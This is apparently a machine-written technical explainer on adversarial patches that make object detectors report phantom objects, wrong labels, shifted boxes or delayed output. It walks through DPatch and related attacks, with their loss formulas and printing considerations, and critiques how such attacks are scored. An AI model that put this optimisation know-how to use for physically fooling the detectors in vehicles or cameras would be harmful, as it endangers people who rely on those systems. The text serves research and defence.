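# Adversarial patches that make object detectors see phantom objects, wrong labels and shifted boxes

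## What does an object detector output, and which parts can a patch change?

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "person" and a score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to find what is around them. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which have a weakness that researchers have studied since about 2013. Anyone who can compute how each pixel affects a network's output can search for pixel values that make the output wrong.

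An adversarial patch is a form of this attack confined to one region of the image, so it can fit on a sticker. The attacker may change that region as visibly as they like. Many patches in the literature hide something from the detector, such as a person or a stop sign. Others make the detector report a car on an empty road, label a stop sign as a sports ball, draw a box beside an object instead of around it, or produce thousands of boxes at once, which delays its output. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that aim to cause delay, in detectors and other kinds of model.

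Each of these errors comes from a change to particular numbers that the detector computes on the way to its list.

### One street photograph in two detectors

Take a photograph 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, showing a road with a parked car, a pedestrian and a stop sign.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example of a two-stage detector. The first stage finds places that might hold an object, and the second labels what is there. The image first passes through a stack of convolutional layers, whose filters respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the stack, to larger shapes. These layers output a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction, with a few hundred numbers at each position.

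A small network called the region proposal network then slides over this grid. At every position it starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. That makes 60 × 40 × 9, or roughly 20,000 anchors for the one photograph. For each anchor the network computes an objectness score (how likely is it that this box holds an object of any class?) and four offsets that move and stretch the anchor to fit. The offsets are relative to the anchor's own size:

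$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}$$

with matching formulas for the vertical position and the height. Suppose an anchor 128 pixels wide sits at horizontal position 400, and the pedestrian is 64 pixels wide and centred at 432. The right offsets are then $t_x = 0.25$ and $t_w = -0.69$. Small errors in these numbers become visible errors in the box.

Most of the 20,000 boxes cover road and sky, and many of the rest cover the same car. A first pass removes overlapping boxes and leaves about 2,000. In the usual test setting, the 300 with the highest objectness, called region proposals, go on to the second stage. For each proposal, the second stage takes the part of the feature map under the box, computes a probability for every class and for "background", and adjusts the box again.

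YOLO is a one-stage detector and has no proposals. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The cell that contains the centre of the car is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts two boxes, with five numbers per box: the two coordinates of the centre, the width, the height, and a confidence that combines the probability of an object with how well the box should fit it. In later versions and most of the attack literature, this confidence is also called objectness. Each cell also predicts one probability for each of 20 classes.

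The final score for a class is the box's confidence multiplied by its cell's probability for that class. If a box has confidence 0.8 and its cell gives "car" a probability of 0.9, the car score is 0.72. Over bare asphalt the confidence might be 0.02, which gives a score of 0.018 even with the same class probability. An attacker who wants the detector to report a car there therefore has to raise the confidence as well as the class probability.

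The original YOLO produced 98 boxes per image. YOLOv2, a frequent target in patch research, produces 1,805, five for each cell in a 19 by 19 grid. YOLO26, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, has an optional dense output with 8,400 boxes per image. Each of these boxes has four numbers for its position and size, and one score per class. There is no separate objectness score, so the class score alone determines whether a box is kept.

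### From thousands of candidates to a short list

Everything up to this point is a candidate box. Two filters turn the candidates into the list that the rest of the system receives.

The detector discards every box whose score is below a chosen confidence threshold. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) used a threshold of 0.1 in its experiments on YOLOv2 and gives the default as 0.25. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) used 0.3, while the default in its software was 0.5. Of these four thresholds, only 0.1 would let a false box with a score of 0.2 count as a detection. This alone makes success rates hard to compare between papers that use different thresholds.

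The second filter removes duplicates by measuring how much boxes overlap. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, they share 5,000 and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33.

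Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. With a limit of 0.45, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box in the pair offset by 20 pixels but keeps both boxes in the pair offset by 50 pixels. Boxes of this size must be offset by about 38 pixels for NMS to keep both. Ren and colleagues set the limit for region proposals at 0.7, at which NMS would keep both boxes even in the first pair.

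Detectors usually run NMS on the final list separately for each class, so a "person" box never deletes a "stop sign" box in the same place. Chen and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN can therefore report one printed sign as both a stop sign and the attacker's chosen class. They counted an attack as a success only when the attacker's class had the highest score. NMS also fails to remove a false box on an empty stretch of road, since no higher-scoring box overlaps it.

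NMS-free detectors don't need this second filter because they are trained to score exactly one box per object highly and give duplicates low scores. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to the YOLO family, and YOLO26 uses it by default, returning at most 300 boxes per image.

In video, a tracker links detections across frames, so that a car detected in successive frames counts as one object. A false box that lasts a single frame may therefore never reach the software that brakes or steers.

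### How researchers score a detector, and what the score misses

Most papers report the effect of a patch as a fall in mean average precision (mAP). A detection is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how average precision is calculated for the widely used COCO benchmark. For each class, the calculation ranks all detections by score, goes down the ranking, and records precision at each level of recall. It then replaces each precision value with the highest one at that recall or above. The average of these values over recall levels is the average precision for that class, and the mean over classes is mAP. COCO also averages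 over several IoU thresholds.

Because mAP depends on how detections rank by score, it can be a misleading measure of phantom objects, meaning detections where no such object exists. Suppose the test images contain ten real cars and the detector finds all ten with scores above 0.8. If a patch adds a hundred phantom cars with scores of 0.3, they all rank below the real ones. Precision is still 100% up to full recall, so the average precision for cars does not change. If the patch instead adds ten phantoms with scores of 0.95 that rank above the real cars, precision reaches only 10 out of 20, and average precision drops to 50%. Yet a system that acts on every box scoring above 0.25 would be far worse off in the first case, because it would act on a hundred phantoms instead of ten.

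A large fall in mAP is also ambiguous, because the single number does not separate phantom boxes from missing objects. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) pasted 100 by 100 pixel patches into COCO images, and the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN fell from 49.0% to 14.4%. The damage included both kinds of error. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) complain that attack papers use incompatible measures, and propose one metric for location errors and another for class errors.

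### How an attacker makes a patch

Training a detector means adjusting its weights until its outputs on known images are right. Making a patch uses the same machinery with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed, and the pixels of the patch change until the outputs are wrong in the way the attacker wants. In general form,

$$\hat{P} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\,J\big(f(A(P, x, l, t))\big)\Big]$$

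where $P$ is the patch, $x$ an image, $l$ a location in it, and $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, $f$ is the detector, and $J$ is a loss, a number that is small when the detector makes the desired error. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random choices of image, location and transformation.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes pasting a patch into an image with a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The new image is (1 − mask) × old image + mask × patch. Updating the patch with the gradient of the loss therefore changes only the pixels inside the patch.

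The attacker starts from some initial pattern, often random noise, and repeats a short loop:

1. Draw some images, and for each a location, a size, a rotation and a brightness.
2. Paste the patch, run the detector and compute the loss.
3. Compute, for every patch pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would lower the loss.
4. Move each pixel a small step in that direction, then clip it, which means forcing it back into the range of colours a real image can hold.

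In the *Segment and Complete* experiments, Liu and colleagues took 200 steps of 0.01 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, enough to move a pixel across the whole range twice. They left out the random draws and optimised a separate patch for each image and location. This gives a stronger attack than a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that also works on images the attacker never used, because a universal perturbation is optimised to lower the loss only on average.

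The averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation, and it comes from work on classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) observed that adversarial images tended to stop working after a slight rotation or a change of viewpoint. To fix this, they drew new transformations at every optimisation step and computed the gradient through them. They varied scale, rotation, position, brightness and noise for flat images, and added camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors for printed objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints, and the classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of the photographs.

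Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the object. A patch's maker can already choose any colours, so for a patch this mostly means covering a larger area.

A detector complicates step 2. Its loss has up to three parts, for class, box position and objectness, and the attacker chooses which to increase or decrease. NMS adds another difficulty because it deletes boxes, and deletion has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the proposal stage normally at each optimisation step, treating the surviving proposals as fixed, and optimising only their classification.

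### Why the toaster patch left detectors alone

The best-known early patch targeted classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a round, brightly coloured sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that because a classifier can give only one label per image, it must learn to pick the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

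A detector makes a prediction for each box. A patch can therefore determine the prediction for the box around itself without affecting the box around a nearby banana. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster and leave its predictions for the rest of the picture unchanged.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN in *DPATCH*, which introduced a patch built for detectors, and found that it had no effect. Their evidence is a few example images, without a measured score. They blame the number of targets, saying that Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification. That is the number of anchors, and by Ren and colleagues' description only about 300 proposals reach the classifier at test time. Their argument still holds, since 300 is far more than one. Another possible reason is that the detector had no toaster class.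 The detectors in the paper's measured experiments can output only 20 classes, and toaster is not among them. If the images came from one of those detectors, it could not have reported a toaster whatever the patch did.

Tests on stop signs give better evidence. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photographs and videos of altered signs that had fooled a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The classifier had received a crop of the sign, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, so the sign always filled the frame in the same way. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its box is never exact. The pattern appears off-centre, at varying sizes, with some of the street around it, and at higher resolution.

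Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, and within months two groups had done so. In 2018 Chen and colleagues printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN reported as a person or a sports ball, and Eykholt and colleagues made signs that YOLOv2 missed. Both groups had changed the optimisation to suit a detector, whereas the toaster patch failed because its makers had optimised it for another kind of output. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all region proposals, and Eykholt and colleagues varied the size and position of the sign so the pattern would work in many grid cells.

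### Which output each attack changes

Names for the attacks vary between papers. Eykholt and colleagues use "creation attack" for an appearing attack, which makes the detector report a chosen object at the patch. Winter and colleagues call it "object fabrication" and classify box-shifting as "other". The attacks themselves differ in which of the detector's output numbers they change.

| Attack | What the patch has to change | Result in the street photograph |
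|---|---|---|
| Appearing attack | Objectness and one class score, upwards, in a box at the patch | A phantom pedestrian on bare asphalt |
| Label-switch attack | Class scores of the boxes on a real object | The stop sign is still found, as a sports ball |
| Box-shifting attack | Position and size offsets of a real object's box | The parked car's box reaches into the next lane |
| Latency attack | Scores of very many candidate boxes, upwards | A flood of boxes passes the threshold and the output comes late |
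| Hiding attack (for contrast) | Scores of all boxes on a real object, downwards | No pedestrian on the list |

The attacks also differ in how many boxes they have to control. One box above the threshold is enough to create a phantom. To hide a stop sign, every box on it has to fall below the threshold, so Eykholt and colleagues minimise the highest stop-sign probability across all boxes in the 361 cells. A label switch is similarly demanding, because any box that keeps the true class can survive next to the new one as a double detection. Unlike hiding, box-shifting has to keep the moved box's score high, or the object disappears from the list.

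The box count alone is not enough to conclude that phantoms are easy to make. Eykholt and colleagues tried a creation attack with stickers and called their results preliminary.

An off-object patch changes the detection of an object it does not overlap. This is possible because the part of the image that can influence an output, called its receptive field, can extend beyond the object. In the larger of Ren and colleagues' two networks, each position of the proposal stage has a receptive field of 228 pixels, more than three times the width of the pedestrian in the example. The original YOLO computes every box from features of the entire image.

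### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights, and can compute exact gradients as in the loop above. The attacker can make the patch well in advance, so there is no time pressure. A black-box attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights, but can send images to the detector and observe its outputs, or make the patch on a different detector and hope it also works on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial access, such as the architecture but not the weights.

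Attacks built against one detector don't reliably work on others. Winter and colleagues tested recent attacks across many detectors and found that they carried over poorly to those based on transformers, the architecture behind language models. These attacks changed the whole image rather than adding a patch, so the result is only weak evidence about patches.

Attacks also differ in where the attacker can intervene. In a digital attack, they edit the image after the camera has taken it, so every patch pixel reaches the detector exactly as computed. In a physical attack, they can only put something in the scene. The printer shifts the patch's colours, and distance, angle, weather and the camera further change how it appears in the image. Eykholt and colleagues add one term to their loss that penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce and another that favours smooth patterns.

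Eykholt and colleagues' tests of a stop-sign poster, a hiding attack optimised on YOLOv2, show both kinds of difficulty. In an indoor laboratory, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames, and Faster R-CNN, which was not used to make the poster, missed it in 85.9%. The detectors differed much more outdoors, where YOLOv2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN missed it in 40.2%.

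## How does DPatch take over the region proposals of a detector?

The toaster patch did nothing to Faster R-CNN because it was optimised for a classifier. Consistent with this, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for classifiers lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO only from 36.88 to 33.62. Liu and colleagues built DPatch for detectors in 2018. They optimised it in the same kind of loop but used the detector's own training loss, changing one input to that loss, the list of objects in the image.

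### One false object replaces the real ones

In ordinary training, every image comes with a list of its real objects, each with a box and a class number. The list for the street photograph would hold the car, the pedestrian and the stop sign. Liu and colleagues replace this list with a single entry whose box covers the patch. If the detector should label a 40-pixel patch in the top left corner as a person, the entry is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], which gives the corner position, the width and height, and the class number for "person". The usual loop then adjusts the patch until the detector's output fits this entry.

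For a targeted patch, which should appear as a chosen class, the objective is

$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\big]$$

where $x$ and $A$ are the image and the pasting operation as before, $s$ is the position of the patch, and $L$ is the detector's full training loss for the class $y_t$ and the box $B_t$ around the patch. An untargeted patch has no chosen class and only has to disable the detector. Its published objective keeps the real labels $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{B}$ and maximises the loss on them:

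$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\big]$$

The training procedure in the same paper doesn't match this formula, because it uses the false entry for untargeted patches too, with class number 0. "Person" is fifteenth in the paper's list of 20 classes, so the count starts at 1, and 0 is presumably background. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) set that convention for what became the second stage of Faster R-CNN. Maximising the loss on the real labels, as the formula does, rewards any error, while the false entry rewards particular errors.

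### What the false label rewards in each stage

In simplified notation, the loss that Ren and colleagues define for the proposal stage is

$$L_{\text{prop}} = a\sum_i \ell_{\text{obj}}(p_i, o_i) + b\sum_i o_i\, \ell_{\text{box}}(t_i, g_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the objectness of anchor $i$, and $o_i$ is its correct value, 1 for an object and 0 for background. The term $\ell_{\text{obj}}$ penalizes wrong objectness, and $\ell_{\text{box}}$ penalizes offsets $t_i$ that differ from the correct offsets $g_i$. The factor $o_i$ removes the offset penalty for background anchors, and the constants $a$ and $b$ are weights.

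The correct answer for each anchor depends on the list of objects. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a listed box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every listed box is below 0.3. In DPatch, the list contains only the patch. The smallest anchors have an area of 128 × 128 pixels, so a 40 × 40 pixel patch reaches an IoU of at most 1,600 / 16,384, about 0.10, with any of them. Only the best-match rule can therefore label anchors as objects, and it labels a few at the patch. Every other anchor becomes background, including those that fit the car and the pedestrian perfectly.

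The patch can therefore lower the loss by raising objectness at its own position and reducing objectness on real objects. If Liu and colleagues kept the usual training settings, suppressing real objects affects the loss more. Ren and colleagues compute the loss on 256 randomly drawn anchors per image and add background anchors when there are too few object anchors, so nearly all 256 would be background here. The penalty for a background anchor is $-\log(1-p_i)$, which is 0.01 for an anchor on bare asphalt with objectness 0.01 and 4.6 for an anchor on the pedestrian with objectness 0.99.

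For each proposal that reaches the second stage, Girshick's loss is

$$L_{\text{second}} = -\log p_u + [u \ge 1]\, L_{loc}(t^u, v)$$

where $u$ is the correct class, $p_u$ the probability the detector gives it, and $L_{loc}$ the penalty for a box that differs from the correct one, $v$. The bracket is 1 for real classes and 0 for background. A proposal whose IoU with the patch's box is at least 0.5 has the attacker's class as its correct answer, so the loss rewards a high probability for "tv", say, and a box that fits the patch. The other proposals have background as their answer.

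With class number 0, even the proposals on the patch should be classified as background. The box term vanishes, and the second-stage loss is lowest when the detector detects nothing. An untargeted DPatch made this way would be closer to a hiding attack on the whole image than to an appearing attack.

How strongly the second stage suppresses distant objects depends on the choice of background examples in training. Girshick draws them only from proposals whose best IoU with a listed box lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A proposal on a pedestrian far from the patch has an IoU of 0, so it would never enter the loss, and only the proposal stage would suppress it. For COCO, Ren and colleagues extended the range down to 0, and with that setting both stages push the pedestrian towards background. Liu and colleagues don't specify which range they used.

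The same false entry works on YOLO. It sets the target confidence high for the grid cell that holds the patch and low for all the other cells.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues attacked detectors trained on Pascal VOC 2007, which has 20 classes. Their default patch is 40 by 40 pixels and sits in the top left corner, but most of the targeted tests used a 20 by 20 patch, which covers 0.2% of a typical 500 by 375 pixel VOC image. They trained each targeted patch for about 200,000 iterations. The damage from the "tv" patch grew fastest in the first 40,000 iterations and levelled off near 180,000.

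For each main test, the table lists the mAP reported in the paper and the plain average of the 20 class scores reported with it. The two columns should agree.

| Detector | Patch | Printed mAP | Average of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 75.10 | 75.33 |
| Faster R-CNN | Untargeted | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | Target tv | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | Target cow | 0.38 | 0.38 |
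| Faster R-CNN | Target bike, fixed corner | 25.14 | 25.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | Target bike, random position | 25.51 | 25.51 |
| Faster R-CNN | Made on YOLO, target person | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| YOLO | None | 65.70 | 65.67 |
| YOLO | Untargeted | 0.00 | 3.40 |
| YOLO | Targeted | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| YOLO | Made on Faster R-CNN | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The results depended heavily on the target class. Patches targeting "cow" and "tv" brought Faster R-CNN's mAP close to zero, while "bike" patches left it at 24.72 and "boat" patches at 33.50. Patch size made almost no difference. "Cow" patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels left an mAP of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.29, respectively.

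The objective averages over positions, but the main results come from patches fixed in the corner. Only the "bike" test compared a fixed patch with one that moved, and since both left an mAP of about 25, Liu and colleagues conclude that location has no influence. The architecture partly supports this, because the proposal stage applies the same filters everywhere, so a shifted patch should produce shifted proposals. But "bike" was a weak target, and an average over whole images can't show whether detection gets worse for objects near the patch than for distant ones. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) credits DPatch with "some location invariance" but notes that Liu and colleagues never searched densely over positions.

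Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, but making a patch requires gradients from a detector, so the term fits only their tests on a different detector. In one of these, a patch made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02, lower than either patch made on YOLO itself. Changing the training data weakened the attack far more. An untargeted patch made with COCO left the VOC-trained detectors with an mAP of 28.00 (Faster R-CNN) and 24.34 (YOLO). It is odd that changing the architecture mattered less than changing the training data, and nothing in the method explains it. When Lee and Kolter retested the attack in 2019, they found that the optimisation never clipped the patch pixels to real colours, which may have given the patch an unfair advantage.

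### Where the proposals went

Liu and colleagues counted where boxes fell across the test images to show how the patch works. On YOLO, the boxes spread over the whole grid without the patch, but with it they gathered in the first two grid cells, where the patch was. The map for Faster R-CNN shows proposals concentrated on the left side of the image, in a looser cluster than on YOLO. Liu and colleagues infer that the patch occupies all the proposals, but a map of frequencies cannot establish this.

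Crowding at the patch also doesn't explain the damage by itself. Faster R-CNN passes on its 300 top-ranked proposals, however low their scores are. When Ren and colleagues cut the list from 300 to 100 in a test with a smaller network, mAP fell only from 56.8 to 55.1, so a patch that filled two thirds of the places with boxes around itself would do little harm. When they ignored objectness and passed on 300 boxes at random, mAP was still 51.4. To bring mAP below 3, a patch has to push the proposals on real objects off the list altogether or spoil the features that the second stage uses to classify them, and the maps can't distinguish these two effects.

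### Errors in the published numbers

The untargeted patch reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0 according to the paper's text, but to 2.90 according to its table. For YOLO, the text and table both give 0, but the class scores average 3.40. The figure of 25.14 for "bike" in a fixed corner looks like 25.41 with two digits swapped. The abstract gives an mAP below 1% on both detectors. By the recomputed averages, the "cow" patches and the patch transferred from Faster R-CNN to YOLO meet that threshold, but the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN and both patches made and tested on YOLO do not.

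One number recurs through the class scores: 9.09, or 9.10 after rounding. It is 100/11, and it almost certainly comes from the way VOC 2007 defines average precision. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains, that benchmark samples precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula, in which the interpolated precision is the highest precision at recall $r$ or above:

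$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \text{Prec}_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

Suppose the top-scoring "dog" detection in the whole test set is a real dog, and the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the dogs. Precision is then 1 at recall 0 and zero at the other ten recall levels, so a single correct box can give the class an average precision of 1/11, or 9.09 points.

Small differences between scores near zero therefore mean very little. For the "tv" patch, the average is 1.44, and three classes that each scored 9.09 account for about 95% of the total. If one of them had scored zero, the average would have been 0.99, close to the printed 0.98. The large fall in scores is still real, because a score of 9.09 means that the detector missed more than nine in ten objects of that class or drew boxes too inaccurate to count.

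### Did the detector see the phantom?

mAP can't answer this, and for a targeted DPatch it is easy to work out why. Imagine a perfect appearing attack, with a phantom television in every test image, scored above every real one, and no other effect. The average precision for "tv" would drop from 73.70 to about zero. The other 19 classes would not change, since a false "tv" box counts only against "tv". The mAP would still be about 71. A fall to 1 has to come from real horses, cars and people that the detector no longer finds, and it could happen without any phantom at all.

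*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which an attack succeeds but average precision does not change. This happens when the attack lowers the scores of all real faces without changing their rank, even if every score falls below the confidence threshold.

The direct evidence for a phantom object in the DPatch paper comes from a few images. In four images with the "tv" patch, Faster R-CNN reported only a television, located at the patch, with a probability of 0.997 or 1.000. The class scores are indirect evidence, and they are mixed. With the target "bike", the score for bikes fell to 0.03 while the other classes kept scores between 9 and 41, as one would expect if phantom bikes outranked the real ones. With the target "cow", however, cows kept a score of 4.57, higher than any other class.

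Some phantoms also had the right class but a misplaced box. For "bike", the class part of the loss fell to about zero after 100,000 iterations, but the box part was still high after 200,000, so the detector reported a bike without placing its box on the patch. YOLO made a similar error under an untargeted patch. It reported a bicycle as a sofa and a person, in a box that had shrunk to a dot. Liu and colleagues count badly placed boxes as successes because they wanted to disable the detector, but these would be failures for an attacker who needs a phantom pedestrian in a particular lane.

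Later papers introduced better measures. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines separate success rates for vanished objects, false objects and wrong classes. In *DisPatch* (2025), which presents a defence, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues count a phantom attack as successful if a false box scores above 0.3 and has an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. In photographs of printed patches made to create phantoms, Faster R-CNN without a defence detected some object at the patch in 58.9% of cases, and an object of the attacker's chosen class in 17.1%.

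### An attack on the proposal stage alone

DPatch feeds a false label into the whole detector. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked only the proposal stage, with faint noise over the entire image. Their method, RAP, considers the proposals that overlap a real object and score above 0.4, and changes the image to lower two losses:

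$$L_{label} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j, \qquad L_{shape} = \sum_j z_j \big[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\big]$$

The switch $z_j$ is 1 for the selected proposals and 0 for the rest, $s_j$ is the objectness score, and the $\Delta$ terms are the predicted offsets. Lowering the label loss lowers the scores, and lowering the shape loss moves the offsets towards $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000. An offset of 1 already moves a box by the full width of its anchor, so this target in effect pushes the boxes as far away as possible. It also makes the gradient of the shape loss enormous. Because the method rescales the combined gradient to a fixed length, the shape loss probably sets the direction of nearly every step.

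RAP computes new noise for every image, in up to 210 steps, and stops early if no selected proposals remain or the noise becomes too visible. On 3,000 COCO images, it lowered the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it only to 58.7. The same noise did much less damage to a Faster R-CNN built on another network, whose mAP fell from 63.5 to 52.7. Li and colleagues also combined noise from five networks to attack R-FCN, a different two-stage detector, and lowered its mAP from 60.1 to 47.0. RAP could change every pixel of every object and still transferred far less well than Liu and colleagues report for a small square in the corner, which is another reason to treat DPatch's transfer results with caution.

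RAP does not reward the creation of phantom objects. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) adapts the same two goals to patterns for real objects. It weights the box term by each proposal's score so that the most confident proposals move furthest.

### Tests from 2025

Recent tests on two-stage detectors mostly place the patch on the object and measure how well it hides the object. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, ran a public software library's version of Robust DPatch, a later variant, against Faster R-CNN for up to 1,000 iterations. They put the patches on five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign. The detector's average confidence in the real object fell from 0.98 to 0.77 when they pasted the patch in digitally, but only to 0.93 when they printed it.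 The lowest score for any object with a digital patch was 0.59, so the detector still reported every object at ordinary thresholds.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Its main results are for patches placed on people and optimised with full access to each detector. Under these attacks, undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 46.37 for "person", and Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, had 28.89. The datasets and patches differ from Liu and colleagues', but these patches did much less damage than the DPatch paper reports for a patch in the corner of the image, even though they were placed directly on their targets.

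## How can a patch affect objects it does not touch?

The DPatch results suggested that a patch in one corner of a picture can make a detector miss a person in the middle, which is surprising because a detector scores every candidate box separately. However, Liu and colleagues had not clipped the patch to real colours. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, repeated the attack with clipping and proposed a different loss that worked better.

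### The retest with real colours

Without clipping, a colour value that should lie between 0 and 1 can reach 7 or −3. A convolutional layer multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products, so a value of 7 contributes seven times as much to the sum as a value of 1, the maximum for a real colour.

DPatch lowers the detector's loss $J$ for a false label $\hat{y}$, in which the patch is the only object:

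$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\, \nabla_P J\big(f(A(P,x,t)),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Lee and Kolter keep the real labels $y$ and raise the loss on them:

$$P \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(P + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_P J(f(A(P,x,t)),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function makes every pixel value change by the same amount before clipping. The second rule is close to the formula that the DPatch paper gives for untargeted patches but does not use in its training procedure.

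They tested both rules on YOLOv3 with COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels, training for 300,000 iterations and keeping the best of five random starts. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Patch pixels | Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 |
| Clipped | 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Clipped | 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

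Clipping explains only part of the difference between the first two rows. The unclipped patches were always 120 pixels wide and sat in the top left corner. The clipped ones appeared anywhere in the image, at widths from 80 to 120 pixels, with small rotations and changes of brightness. Lee and Kolter did not test a clipped patch in a fixed corner, so these numbers don't show how much of DPatch's original strength came from impossible colours. The comparison within each row is sound, and their loss clearly does better.

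The conclusion that mAP drops from 55.4 to single digits overstates the clipped patch's effect. On the full validation set, mAP fell to single digits only at the threshold of 0.5, where the score without a patch is 40.9. The patch is also not small, since at 80 to 120 pixels it covers about 4% to 8% of the image.

Lee and Kolter suspect that the false label works so much worse because it is too easy to satisfy. The label places its one object in a single grid cell, and once the detector recognises the patch there, the class and box parts of the loss are nearly as low as they can go. Detecting a real person elsewhere adds only an objectness penalty. The detector often detected the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else. With the real labels, every cell that a real object covers contributes to the loss, which grows most when the detector misses all the objects.

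This is plausible, but they did not test it. How little the objectness penalty matters depends on how the detector's loss weights its parts.

The loss on the real labels also rises when the detector reports objects in empty places, so maximizing it encourages phantoms as well as misses. Lee and Kolter plotted the confidence of the boxes before NMS for one image and found most of the high values at the patch. A fall in mAP could therefore come partly from false boxes.

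Their webcam test is more direct evidence of suppression. They printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3, in natural light. In the published frames, YOLOv3 no longer detects some objects that the patch does not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stays still. The effect weakened with distance. When the patch was at the side of the scene, it had to be larger to suppress objects on the far side, and some confident detections remained. They do not report how many frames or objects they tested.

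### How far the influence of a pixel reaches

A weaker effect at a distance is what one would expect from the way convolutional layers combine pixels. Take three layers with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2, which means that the filter moves two positions at a time. Along one row of the image:

- A value in the first layer's output depends on 3 pixels.
- A value in the second layer depends on three neighbouring values of the first. Their windows start at pixels 1, 3 and 5, and together cover pixels 1 to 7.
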